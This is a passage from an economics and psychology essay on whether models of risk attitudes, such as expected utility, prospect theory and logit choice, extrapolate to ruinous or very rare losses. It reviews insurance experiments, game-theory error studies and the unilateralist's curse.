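Extrapolating from small sums to large ones can fail even when every probability is one half. The economist Matthew Rabin proved this for expected utility in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). Suppose a person dislikes risk and, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If this person maximises the expected utility of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

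The reason is that the small refusal requires the value of an extra dollar to fall quickly. If the possible gain of $110 adds no more utility than the possible loss of $100 removes, the dollar at the top of that $210 range can be worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at the bottom. The same must hold over the next $210, and the next. Adding up all possible gains gives at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310,

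measured in dollars at their present value to the person. Even infinite wealth would be worth no more than that. Going down, each dollar becomes at least 11/10 as valuable every $210, so a loss of $1,680 costs at least 2,400 of the same units. No gain could compensate for it. Rabin's more careful bounds bring the loss down to $1,000.

Few people would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion, so something in the model must be wrong. Rabin concluded that the curvature of utility cannot be the main reason people refuse small favourable bets and suggested that loss aversion explains it better. Jaspersen and colleagues report that explaining real insurance choices by curvature alone may also require implausibly strong risk aversion.

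Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, extended the argument to models that abandon expected utility and showed that a wide range of them have similar problems. Some of their results assume that people also refuse small favourable bets when their wealth is already uncertain. This assumption is demanding but natural, since hardly anyone's future wealth is certain.

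*Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision Under Risk?* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2013) applies the same kind of reasoning to probability weights. A simple version assumes that value is proportional to money. If someone always prefers a two-in-ten chance of $100 to a one-in-ten chance of $300, whatever chance of $300 they already have in the rest of the gamble, then each further tenth of probability must add at least twice as much weight as the one before. The upper five tenths together carry at least 32 times the weight of the lower five, so a 50% chance has a weight of at most 1/33. This person would choose a sure $100 over an even chance of $3,000. Explaining caution by probability weights instead of curvature can therefore lead to equally implausible predictions.

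Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) reply in *Rejecting Small Gambles Under Expected Utility* that Rabin's premise is too strong, because refusing the small bet at every level of wealth already implies far more risk aversion than researchers usually find. If people would accept the bet once they became richer, the theorem does not apply. This weakens the case against expected utility but doesn't make extrapolation safer, because a modeller who sees someone refuse the bet today would still need to know what that person would do at levels of wealth that nobody has observed.

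Another reply, from *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2006), is that Rabin's theorem applies to utility defined over total wealth. If people care about changes in income instead, refusing a bet at their current wealth does not imply refusing it at every other level of wealth, so the theorem's argument fails. Prospect theory avoids Rabin's conclusion in this way. Under the 1992 estimates, a person accepts a 50-50 bet whenever the gain is more than about 2.7 times the loss.

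But that ratio is the same for every sum, so the theory predicts that a person with $1 million would stake all of it on a coin toss that could win them $2.8 million. This is about as hard to believe as Rabin's example. Prospect theory avoids his conclusion by leaving out total wealth, but it therefore assigns the same value to a $100,000 loss whether it bankrupts a family or a billionaire would barely notice it.

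## How do people choose when losses are very large or very rare?

Insurance experiments give the most direct evidence on rare losses, because participants can pay to remove a risk whose size and probability the experimenter controls. The 1992 formulas predict that a typical person will pay somewhat more than the fair price to remove a 1% risk. But in several experiments, many people paid nothing and many others paid far more than the formulas predict.

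### Paying nothing or paying far too much

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance over many rounds. In their first experiment, the possible loss was $4 and its probability ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. A second experiment kept the probability at 1% and raised the loss to $40. The same split appeared and persisted over 50 rounds.

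The 1992 formulas predict that a person would pay at most about $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40. If half the bidders offered nothing and half offered $2, the average bid would match this prediction even though no individual bid did.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found a similar split with large sums and much smaller probabilities. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous instead of exact, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. Their offers depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

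In the same experiment, making the ambiguous probability 1,000 times larger had almost no effect on what people would pay. As the probability rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, the 1992 formula increases the weight of a loss more than a hundredfold, and Prelec's function with an exponent of 0.767 increases it about twentyfold. The straight line with a jump at zero hardly changes over that range, so it comes closest to the behaviour of those who paid. It cannot describe those who paid nothing, unless they ignored the loss entirely. The comparison is rough, because participants facing ambiguous odds may not have realised how much the probability had changed.

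Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser describe how people overreact to frightening risks in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. Frightened people focus on the outcome and pay little attention to its probability, so they may value removing one risk almost as much as removing another that is 20 times as likely.

Neglect seems less common in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern* (Robinson and Botzen, 2018), which surveyed 1,041 Dutch homeowners. The homeowners imagined buying a €240,000 house that a flood could damage by €60,000, with no government compensation. They stated the most they would pay for insurance at nine annual flood probabilities, from one in 10,000 to 95%. At one in 10,000, about a quarter would pay nothing. At 1%, fewer than a tenth would pay nothing, and most of these would pay nothing at every probability.

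The answers contained a lot of error. After Robinson and Botzen excluded the 59 people who never wanted insurance, nearly half of the rest offered more at least once for protection against a less likely flood than against a more likely one. People who worried about flooding, or expected to regret being uninsured, tended to start paying at lower probabilities. But worry and regret together explained only about 2% of the variation in that starting point, and income and education did not help to predict it. These measures would therefore poorly predict whether a particular homeowner would ignore a rare flood.

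### Does rarity itself discourage people from insuring?

An older finding suggests that people mostly neglect rare losses. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), Paul Slovic and colleagues reported laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. They proposed that each further dollar lost might hurt less than the one before, as prospect theory later assumed, or that people might not protect themselves against losses whose probability falls below some threshold.

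Later experimenters doubted this result and found the opposite when they used real money. Participants first earned $60 by answering a general-knowledge quiz, so any loss would come out of their earnings. They then decided whether to buy insurance against each of 18 gambles. Orange and white balls in a basket represented the chance of a loss, and one randomly chosen decision counted for payment. When the expected loss and the mark-up on the premium stayed the same, participants bought more insurance against the rarer losses. The experimenters concluded that low probability alone could not explain why people fail to insure against disasters.

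But if the expected loss stays the same, a rarer loss must be larger, so participants may have responded to its size. Morone and Ozdemir (2012), in *Black swan protection*, varied size and probability separately. Their 96 students in Jena earned between 200 and 500 units of experimental money, then faced a 1% or 0.5% chance of losing all or half of it. For each unit they kept, three randomly chosen students received €1 and the others received 2 cents. The students' average monthly income was €348.

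Half the students stated the most they would pay for insurance. To protect everything they had earned, they offered an average of 136 units when the chance of loss was 1% and 131 when it was 0.5%. The 1992 formulas predict a fall of about 40%. When only half the money was at risk, the average offer at 1% was 106 units. This fall was statistically significant but smaller than the halving that the formulas predict. The other students decided whether to buy insurance at its fair price, and their decisions depended more on the probability of the loss than on its size. Both groups faced the same risks, so the form of the question affected whether probability or size mattered more.

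Students with 500 units at risk offered an average of 179 to remove a 1% chance of losing them all, far above the fair price of 5 and the price of about 13 that the 1992 formulas predict. The computer drew the price of insurance from between zero and the student's total earnings, which may have raised the offers by making a high price seem reasonable. The offers also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical student offered.

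Other participants behaved much more as expected utility predicts. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly described a web experiment in which people chose over several periods whether to insure against a hurricane. Participants knew the probability and size of the loss, and that neither would change. The choices of 63% were consistent with expected utility, though Kunreuther and Pauly note that these people may have followed another rule that led to the same choices.

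### Flood insurance and the period people consider

Low uptake of flood insurance seems at first to support the idea that people neglect rare disasters. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, cite an official estimate that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. Robinson and Botzen cite American research in which many homeowners went without it even when the government subsidised the premiums.

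These figures cannot show how people weight a probability they know, because some homeowners may never have learned their risk, while others may have been unable to afford the premium or expected the government to help. After Harvey, the federal government paid more than $1.2 billion in housing assistance. Sellers and advertising also affect who buys insurance. An experiment can exclude most of these influences.

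Chaudhry and colleagues investigated whether people ignore flood risk because they usually hear about it one year at a time. A 1% annual risk amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years, but the annual figure may seem too small to worry about. In the first of their six online experiments, 1,076 people repeatedly chose between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Half saw the 1% figure, and the others saw the equivalent chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. In the first round, about 58% of those shown the 1% figure took the sure loss. The 30-play figure raised this share by about 12 percentage points.

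A second experiment, with 2,076 people, described the same choice as flood insurance. The share buying insurance rose from 62% to about 77%. Among 1,019 people living in flood-prone areas, who were already more inclined to insure, it rose from 72% to about 78%. The effect did not fade over 15 rounds in which participants learned after every decision whether a loss had occurred.

Expected utility does not explain this effect, because both descriptions refer to the same risk and the same price. The 1992 formulas do not explain it either, because they predict that the longer period would make insurance less attractive. They make the gamble about 2.3 times as bad as the sure loss for a single round, but only about 1.1 times as bad as 30 sure losses when someone evaluates 30 rounds together. The ratio falls because people overweight moderate probabilities much less than small ones. A threshold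 fits the results better, since some people who dismiss a 1% chance will take a 26% chance seriously.

### Large sums of money

Much of the evidence on large stakes concerns gains. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave participants ten choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. At the lowest stakes, the safer gamble paid $2 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or 10 cents. A person who cared only about the average payment would choose the safer gamble four times. Participants chose it 5.2 times on average at these stakes and 7.2 times when Holt and Laury multiplied every payment by 90, which raised the top prize to $346.50. Scaling up hypothetical payments made little difference to participants' choices.

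Holt and Laury could fit their data only with a utility function in which caution increases with the stakes. This matters for extrapolation because a power function of money, such as the one in the 1992 formulas, predicts the same choices at every scale. Fewer than 20 people in their experiment faced the largest payments, and critics pointed out that everyone had made the low-stakes choices first. Holt and Laury later repeated the experiment with different people at each level of stakes and still found more caution when the real payments were large.

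Television game shows offer prizes far larger than most researchers can afford. The top prize in the Dutch version of *Deal or No Deal* was €5 million. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants on the show from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Each contestant owns a closed briefcase containing an unknown prize. Contestants open other briefcases to rule out the prizes inside them, and a banker makes offers to buy their own.

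Game-show contestants took more risks after opening briefcases that eliminated large prizes, and also after unusually good luck. One Dutch contestant, Frank, had lost his chance at €500,000 and had only two possible prizes left, €10 and €10,000. He refused a sure €6,000, more than the average of the two, and went home with €10. Prospect theory can explain this if Frank still judged the offer against what he had expected to win, a comparison that a model based only on the remaining prizes would leave out.

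When Post and colleagues ran the game show Deal or No Deal in a classroom for much smaller prizes, students behaved much like the television contestants. This suggests that people may judge a sum partly by comparing it with the other sums in the same game. Holt and Laury's participants, however, became more cautious at higher stakes, so the two studies differ on how the size of the stakes affects choices. In both studies, a single measure of risk aversion cannot describe all the choices.

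Results for losses are less clear. Etchart-Vincent (2004) examined whether probability weights depend on the size of the loss. Morone and Ozdemir cite her work for the idea that some people attend to the probability of a loss and others to its size, which could explain the split in insurance demand. In *Rationality on the Rise* (2010), Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues found that higher stakes made people more cautious about gains, mainly because their probability weights changed, but found no consistent change for losses. Modellers usually estimate the value and weighting functions separately and then multiply the results, which would be wrong if the weight of a probability depends on how much is at stake.

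### Ruin and death

Researchers have had to rely largely on hypothetical questions to study losses that would ruin someone. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, asked more than 200 managers to choose between investments that could miss a target. Most managers preferred the riskier investment when the possible losses were survivable, as prospect theory predicts, but many switched to the safer one when a possible loss would have ruined the firm.

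Kahneman and Tversky had allowed for this reversal in 1979, but the standard value function omits it. The managers were experienced in business, but no firm's survival depended on their answers. The result is therefore good evidence that managers consider ruin different from other losses, but weaker evidence of what they would do when a real firm was in trouble and the safe option meant admitting failure.

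In *The influence of fear in decisions*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) asked people whether they would swallow one of a billion pills, exactly one of which was lethal, in return for about €150,000, and many refused.

Someone who is indifferent to risk over money and refuses €150,000 to take a pill with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them would have to value their life at more than €150 trillion. Driving a single mile in the United States carries a higher average risk of death, and people do that for very small benefits. Chanel and Chichilnisky argue that fear of a catastrophe can lead people to make choices that expected utility cannot describe. Participants may also have doubted that anyone could guarantee such odds, or objected to being paid to risk their lives. We cannot tell from a refusal which of these reasons applied, or how the same person would respond to an equally small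 risk that came with an ordinary task.

### Do fitted models transfer to new choices?

A model may describe one set of choices well and still fail on another, even when the stakes are similar. *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019) tested this with 1,730 people, some of them students and the others recruited online. The study fitted 17 models, including expected utility and prospect theory, to each person's choices between lotteries. It then used the models to predict how much insurance the same person would buy in 12 situations with different prices and probabilities of loss.

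Every model predicted the level of insurance less accurately than random guessing. The lottery choices were typical, with a median loss-aversion coefficient of 2.7 and most participants overweighting small probabilities. The models could predict, to a small extent, who would buy more insurance than others in the same situation, but even in the best case, a predicted difference of 10 percentage points in coverage corresponded to an actual difference of only 0.8 points.

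A model can do worse than guessing if it makes strong predictions that are wrong. Expected utility, for example, predicted that people would respond to the price of insurance more than six times as strongly as they did. All the models predicted at least as much coverage for rare losses as for more frequent ones, but participants bought more coverage when the loss was more likely. This buying pattern conflicts with the results of the experiment in which participants had earned $60 from a quiz, although that experiment made the rarer losses larger to keep the expected loss constant.

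The change from lotteries to insurance explains only part of the failure. Jaspersen and colleagues also fitted a model to some of each person's insurance choices and used it to predict the others. It predicted them better than the models based on lotteries, but less well than assuming that each person would always buy their own average amount of coverage. A record of what a person did in similar situations may therefore predict their behaviour in a new one better than a theory of risk attitudes does.

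In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues compared economic models with machine-learning algorithms on data in which people stated the sure amount they would accept instead of a gamble. The algorithms predicted better when the training and test data came from the same study or group of people, but the economic models were more reliable when they were fitted to some groups and tested on others.

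The two results are compatible because people in Andrews and colleagues' data were always pricing gambles, whereas Jaspersen and colleagues moved from lotteries to insurance. Andrews and colleagues also derived ranges for the error to expect in a new setting, which are valid if that setting resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones. A catastrophic decision would not be such a draw, so the ranges are not guaranteed to hold for it.

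Recent machine-learned models are trained on far more data, but mostly on choices with the same kind of stakes. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment, and it also did well when the story or structure of a task changed. But participants in such experiments typically play for points or small payments. More data of this kind would improve predictions of similar choices, but it wouldn't show how people behave when they could lose everything.

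### What no ethical experiment can test

Small probabilities are easy to create in an experiment. A researcher can use the result of a public lottery, as Chaudhry and colleagues did, and could combine several draws to reach a probability of one in a million. Large losses are harder to create because no ethics committee would let a researcher take someone's house or endanger their life. Participants therefore usually risk money that the researcher gave them or that they earned minutes earlier.

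Researchers often reduce the real stakes further by paying only a few participants. The table shows what people could actually lose in four of the experiments.

| Experiment | Probabilities of loss | Largest real loss | Who played for real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClelland and colleagues, second experiment | 1% | $40 | Bidders faced real monetary consequences |
| Morone and Ozdemir | 0.5% and 1% | €500 | Everyone, but only three at the full rate |
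| Chaudhry and colleagues | 1% | $45 | One participant in 100 |
| Robinson and Botzen | 0.01% to 95% | €600 | One of 624 participants |

Robinson and Botzen paid only 1% of the stated amounts, so the €60,000 flood in the Dutch survey became a loss of €600. A decision about the one-in-10,000 flood also had only a small chance of counting, so the expected real loss was about a thousandth of a cent. Chaudhry and colleagues cite experiments in which participants were as motivated when only a random few were paid as when everyone was. Robinson and Botzen also found that real payment did not affect the probability at which people began to buy insurance. But Holt and Laury found a large difference between real and hypothetical choices when the payments were high, so results from small incentives may not hold for ruinous losses.

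Harm to other people is just as hard to reproduce in an experiment. An experimenter can describe it to volunteers or let them reduce a small donation to someone else, but cannot make them responsible for a real disaster. Field studies do include real ruin, but researchers rarely know what probability the decision-maker had in mind or what would have happened under different odds.

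## Do bounded-rationality models predict fewer mistakes when a mistake costs everything?

Experimenters cannot make people risk their homes or lives, but a model of human error still predicts how likely someone is to make a ruinous mistake. That prediction depends heavily on the model. If two models both predict a 10% error rate when the loss from a mistake is 1 unit, their predicted error rates can differ by a factor of more than 300 million when the loss is 10 units.

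### Logit choice and quantal response

In logit choice, a person picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(λu_i) / Σ_j exp(λu_j),

where u_i is the expected payoff of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and λ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in payoff. When λ is zero, as *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) explains, people choose at random, and as λ grows without limit they always choose the best option. With only two options, one of which is worse by c units, the probability of a mistake is

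1 / (1 + exp(λc)).

Suppose people make a mistake 10% of the time when it loses them 1 unit. Then exp(λ) is 9, so λ is about 2.2, and each further unit of loss divides the odds of a mistake by 9. The error rate falls to 1.2% when the loss is 2 units. When the loss is 10 units, the rate is 1/(1 + 9^10), or about 3 in 10 billion.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the idea to games, where each player's payoffs depend on what the others do. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players make errors of this kind and correctly allow for the others' errors. If each player applies the logit formula to the others' equilibrium choice probabilities, the formula returns that player's own equilibrium probabilities. As λ rises, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody errs.

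### Why ordinary choices may not settle the matter

The figure of 3 in 10 billion depends on λ staying the same as the stakes grow. People may instead judge a difference in payoff relative to the other payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten would then divide λ by ten, and the error rate would remain 10%. The rate also remains 10% if errors are trembles, such as pressing the wrong button, because the probability of a tremble does not depend on the stakes.

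People could also make both kinds of error, so the last column of the table adds a 0.1% chance of a tremble to logit choice with a fixed λ.

| Cost of the mistake | Logit, fixed λ | Logit relative to stakes, or a tremble | Logit, fixed λ, plus a 0.1% tremble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 10% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 3 in 10 billion | 10% | 0.1% |

An experimenter who doubled the cost of the mistake could usually distinguish an error rate of 1.2% from one of 10% with about 100 choices at each cost. If the cost rose by only a tenth, the fixed-λ model would predict a fall from 10% to 8.2%, which would take about 4,000 choices at each cost to detect. The small tremble is much harder to detect. Even 3,000 high-stakes choices without an error would not quite rule out a rate of 0.1%, yet adding that tremble makes the 10-unit mistake about 3.5 million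 times as likely.

Small changes in λ also greatly change the predicted rate of mistakes. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that a λ of 1.05 best fits a well-known set of experiments with two players and two actions each. With that value, a mistake that loses 10 of those experiments' payoff units would occur about once in 36,000 choices, roughly 100,000 times as often as with a λ of 2.2. A modeller cannot safely apply a λ fitted to one game to another. According to *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023), people play close to Nash equilibrium in some games and far from it in others, even after adjusting for differences in payoffs.

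λ may itself depend on incentives. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes a theoretical model in which stronger incentives make the players' learning less stable, which lowers their sensitivity to payoffs. In one example, raising an incentive parameter from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces sensitivity from 0.30 to 0.23, so behaviour changes less than a fixed λ would predict. The same paper considers a formula that squares the payoff shortfall before applying the exponential. Matched to a 10% error rate at a cost of 1, the squared version makes the 10-unit mistake far rarer still, at less than one in 10^95.

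Quantal response models have fitted data from many experiments, but a good fit is weak evidence unless the modeller restricts the errors in advance. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions the approach can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game. The logit formula is one such assumption. It makes the model testable, but it also produces the extremely small predicted error rates at high stakes.

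In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), larger payoffs changed people's choices in 66% of the problems, and in 74% when participants could see the full probability distribution of the outcomes. The effect varied from problem to problem, and the changes among participants who saw the distribution were uncorrelated with those among participants who did not. People evidently respond to stakes, but a single λ, whether fixed or proportional to the stakes, would not capture such varied responses.

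### Trembling hands and proper equilibrium

Game theorists introduced trembles, which are small chances that a player acts by mistake, to remove implausible equilibria. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed that an equilibrium should survive a very small chance that any player takes any available action. This rules out strategies that make sense only if the other side never makes a mistake. Selten let the probability of a tremble shrink to zero, so his theory does not predict how often people make mistakes in any real decision.

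Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, adds the assumption that people try harder to avoid worse mistakes. If one mistake harms a player more than another, its probability must be at most a tiny fraction, such as 1%, of the other's. Only the ranking matters, so the same limit applies whether the worse mistake is twice as bad or a million times as bad. Experiments are needed to test whether people behave this way.

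### Experiments that change the cost of an error

Beard and Beil (1994), in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, used a game for two players. The first could take a safe payment or rely on the second, who then chose between two outcomes, one of which was better for both. In one version, the safe payment was $9.75. The better outcome paid the first player $10 and the second $5, while the worse one paid the first player $3 and the second $4.75. A mistake by the second player therefore cost that player 25 cents and the first player $7.

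In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) ran a similar game in which the second player's mistake cost either 60 cents or 2 cents. The table gives both studies' results, converted from the percentages compiled in *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab?* (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, 2011).

| Version | Cost of the mistake to the second player | First players who relied on the second | Mistakes by second players |
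|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and Beil, safe payment $9.75 | $0.25 | 12 of 35 | 2 of 12 |
| Beard and Beil, safe payment $7 | $0.25 | 20 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Beard and Beil, costlier mistake | $2.00 | 17 of 32 | 0 of 17 |
| Goeree and Holt, costly mistake | $0.60 | 21 of 25 | 0 of 21 |
| Goeree and Holt, cheap mistake | $0.02 | 12 of 25 | 3 of 12 |

Second players made 5 mistakes in 44 choices when a mistake cost 25 cents or less, and none in 38 choices when it cost 60 cents or more. This agrees with logit choice and Myerson's assumption, but the evidence is weak. Nobody made a mistake in one of the 25-cent versions, and 38 choices without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of almost 8%. The most a player could lose by making a mistake was $2.

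First players had good reason to be wary of relying on second players. In Beard and Beil's first version, relying on the second player earned more than playing safe only if the second player avoided the mistake more than 96% of the time. Second players avoided it in 10 of 12 cases, so first players who relied on them earned $8.83 on average, less than the safe $9.75. In Goeree and Holt's version where the mistake cost the second player 2 cents, first players who relied on the second player averaged 72.5 cents, less than the safe 80. Selten's requirement rules out an equilibrium in which the first player plays safe for fear of the mistake, because the second player always earns more by avoiding it. But about half the first players in the 2-cent version played safe. When Goeree and Holt multiplied the payoffs by five but kept the cost of the mistake at 2 cents, 80% played safe.

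A mistake that costs little can persist even with practice. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn had 30 second players face Beard and Beil's first version ten times, with amounts in euros. The second players chose the worse option 19% of the time and did not improve. A mistake cost them 25 cents only if the first player had relied on them in that round and the round was the one in ten that counted for payment. The average cost was therefore about 1 cent. Twelve of them never made the mistake, and the other 18 made it between one and seven times. Paying both players equally when they cooperated did not reduce the errors, so resentment of the first player's higher earnings cannot easily explain them.

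Effects were larger in another game, the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever claimed more pays the other a fixed penalty. Each does best by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 180 cents, nearly 80% of Goeree and Holt's 50 participants claimed about the minimum. With a penalty of 5 cents, about as many claimed the maximum, and the average claim was 280.

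Goeree and Holt also report a repeated version with claims between 80 and 200. In the last rounds, the average claim was 195 with a penalty of 5 and 81 with a penalty of 80. A logit equilibrium closely predicted the distributions of these claims. Errors reinforce one another in this game because a person who expects others to claim too much should also claim more. The results are evidence against a tremble model in which the error rate doesn't depend on the cost of the error. They do not show whether λ is fixed, because raising the penalty while keeping the same range of claims made mistakes costlier both absolutely and relative to the other payoffs.

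### Mistaken beliefs

High stakes reduce errors in logit choice only if people know which option is better. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes quantal response equilibrium as a model of choices rather than beliefs. Its players judge the payoffs correctly but sometimes choose the worse option.

Higher stakes can make logit choice predict more mistakes when the decision-maker underestimates the danger. Suppose a manager can gain 1 unit by releasing a product but will lose 1,000 if it proves dangerous. The true chance of danger is 1%, so releasing the product has an expected value of about −9. The manager believes the chance is 0.01%, which makes the expected value seem to be about +0.9. With a λ of 2.2, logit choice predicts an 88% chance of release. If the gain and the loss both become ten times larger, the predicted chance of holding back falls from 12% to about one in 400 million.

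Higher stakes could still help by prompting the manager to test the product. A perfect test would avoid the loss of 1,000 whenever the product was dangerous, so it is worth 10 units at the true probability of danger. But the manager puts that probability at 0.01% and therefore values the test at only 0.1 units. If it costs 0.2, the manager will skip it. If both stakes were ten times larger, the manager would value the test at 1 unit and buy it at the same price. A manager who put the probability at one in a million would skip the test in both cases.

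Rational inattention, a theory developed by the economist Christopher Sims, generalises this calculation. People choose how much information to acquire, and more precise information costs more. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that, with a standard measure of this cost, people's choices follow a version of the logit formula. This version gives extra weight to options that seemed better beforehand, and its λ is the inverse of the cost of information. If that cost stays the same, people facing higher stakes learn more and make fewer mistakes.

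The theory gives a reason to expect fewer errors at high stakes, but it also implies exceptions. Someone who is certain that a danger does not exist has no reason to look for it, however high the stakes. Others may look and find little, because no test can reveal how an unprecedented system will behave. Extra effort may not reduce errors either, as Enke and colleagues found when they offered students large bonuses.

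### The unilateralist's curse

Mistaken beliefs become more dangerous when any one of several people can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their example, an act is worth −1 and people's errors in judging its value have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that somebody acts rises from 16% with one person to 58% with five.

One historical example of the unilateralist's curse is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and one favourable judgment was enough to start a lasting plague. The curse can also work in reverse when any member of a group can veto a project, because one person who is too pessimistic can then block a good one.

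A careful person would notice that their own decision matters only if nobody else acts. In that case the others have probably judged the act harmful, so the person has reason to distrust their own favourable view. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such people should be when the values of possible acts also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each of two people should act only if the apparent value exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. If four people followed this rule, the chance that at least one would carry out the act worth −1 would fall from about 50% to 9%. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this way in practice.

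*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful. It cites evidence that firms bidding in federal auctions allow for a similar problem, in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. In the essay's main example, 15 people must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each person's impression of the paper is right 75% of the time, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly staying silent.

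If everyone followed their impression, somebody would publish a harmful paper about 99% of the time. Rational people with a favourable impression would publish only about 15% of the time, which would reduce the chance of a harmful publication to about 43%. They would also suppress about 18% of beneficial papers. A majority vote would do much better than either, approving a harmful paper less than 2% of the time.

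Rational people would be far more careful if a mistake could be catastrophic. If wrongly publishing were 99 times as bad as wrongly staying silent, a person would need to be 99% sure that the paper was beneficial. No single impression in the example gives more than 75% confidence, so nobody would publish. This protection depends on people knowing how bad the harm could be, and they often disagree about that.

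Critics also object that acting alone has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, though they suspect successes are easier to remember than failures. Stuart Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he argues, for example, that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects can reasonably pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers.

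The 58% figure also assumes that people err independently. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five acts falls to about 41%. If all five make exactly the same error, it is 16%, the same as for one person. People who read the same reports or copy one another's methods are therefore less exposed to the curse than the simple model implies.

But shared errors also weaken the remedies. A vote among five people who make the same error is no better than one person's judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which most people follow one guru, so acting against the guru looks unilateral even when the people who think independently agree that the guru is wrong.

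Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says future AI combines all three. There is little data on rare disasters, so people have to rely on models and can reach very different conclusions. If the act were worth −10 and judgments still had a standard deviation of 1, practically nobody would mistake it for a good idea. But if the standard deviation also rose to 10, the chance that at least one of five people would act would still be 58%.

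## What do people learn from experience when the disaster has not yet happened?

People who face a rare danger seldom know its exact probability. They judge it mainly from what has happened so far, which usually does not include the disaster. In the studies behind prospect theory and in most insurance experiments, researchers told participants the odds, so the results may not apply to an engineer or an official whose main evidence is a run of safe outcomes. Psychologists call choices based on stated odds "decisions from description" and choices based on observed outcomes "decisions from experience".

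### Stated odds and sampled outcomes

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between gambles. Half the students read the amounts and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

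In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, which is the choice the 1992 version of prospect theory predicts. Of those who learned about the options by clicking, only 28% did. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always as if the students who learned by clicking gave rare events too little weight. The stakes were tiny, since 32 points equalled 64 cents, and "rare" meant a probability between 2.5% and 20%.

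Much of the difference came from which outcomes the students happened to draw. They typically made only 15 draws in total. Twelve of them drew the 32-point loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve gambled. Of the 13 who drew it at least as often as expected, six gambled. Recent draws also seemed to count for more, and a rare event is seldom among them. The later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

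### Why a short record usually looks safe

A one-in-1,000 event has about a 90% chance of never occurring in 100 trials, by the formula used earlier for a run of safe decisions, (1 − p)^n.

| Probability of the event | Absent from 20 trials | Absent from 100 trials | Absent from 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | Practically never |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
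| One in a million | 99.998% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

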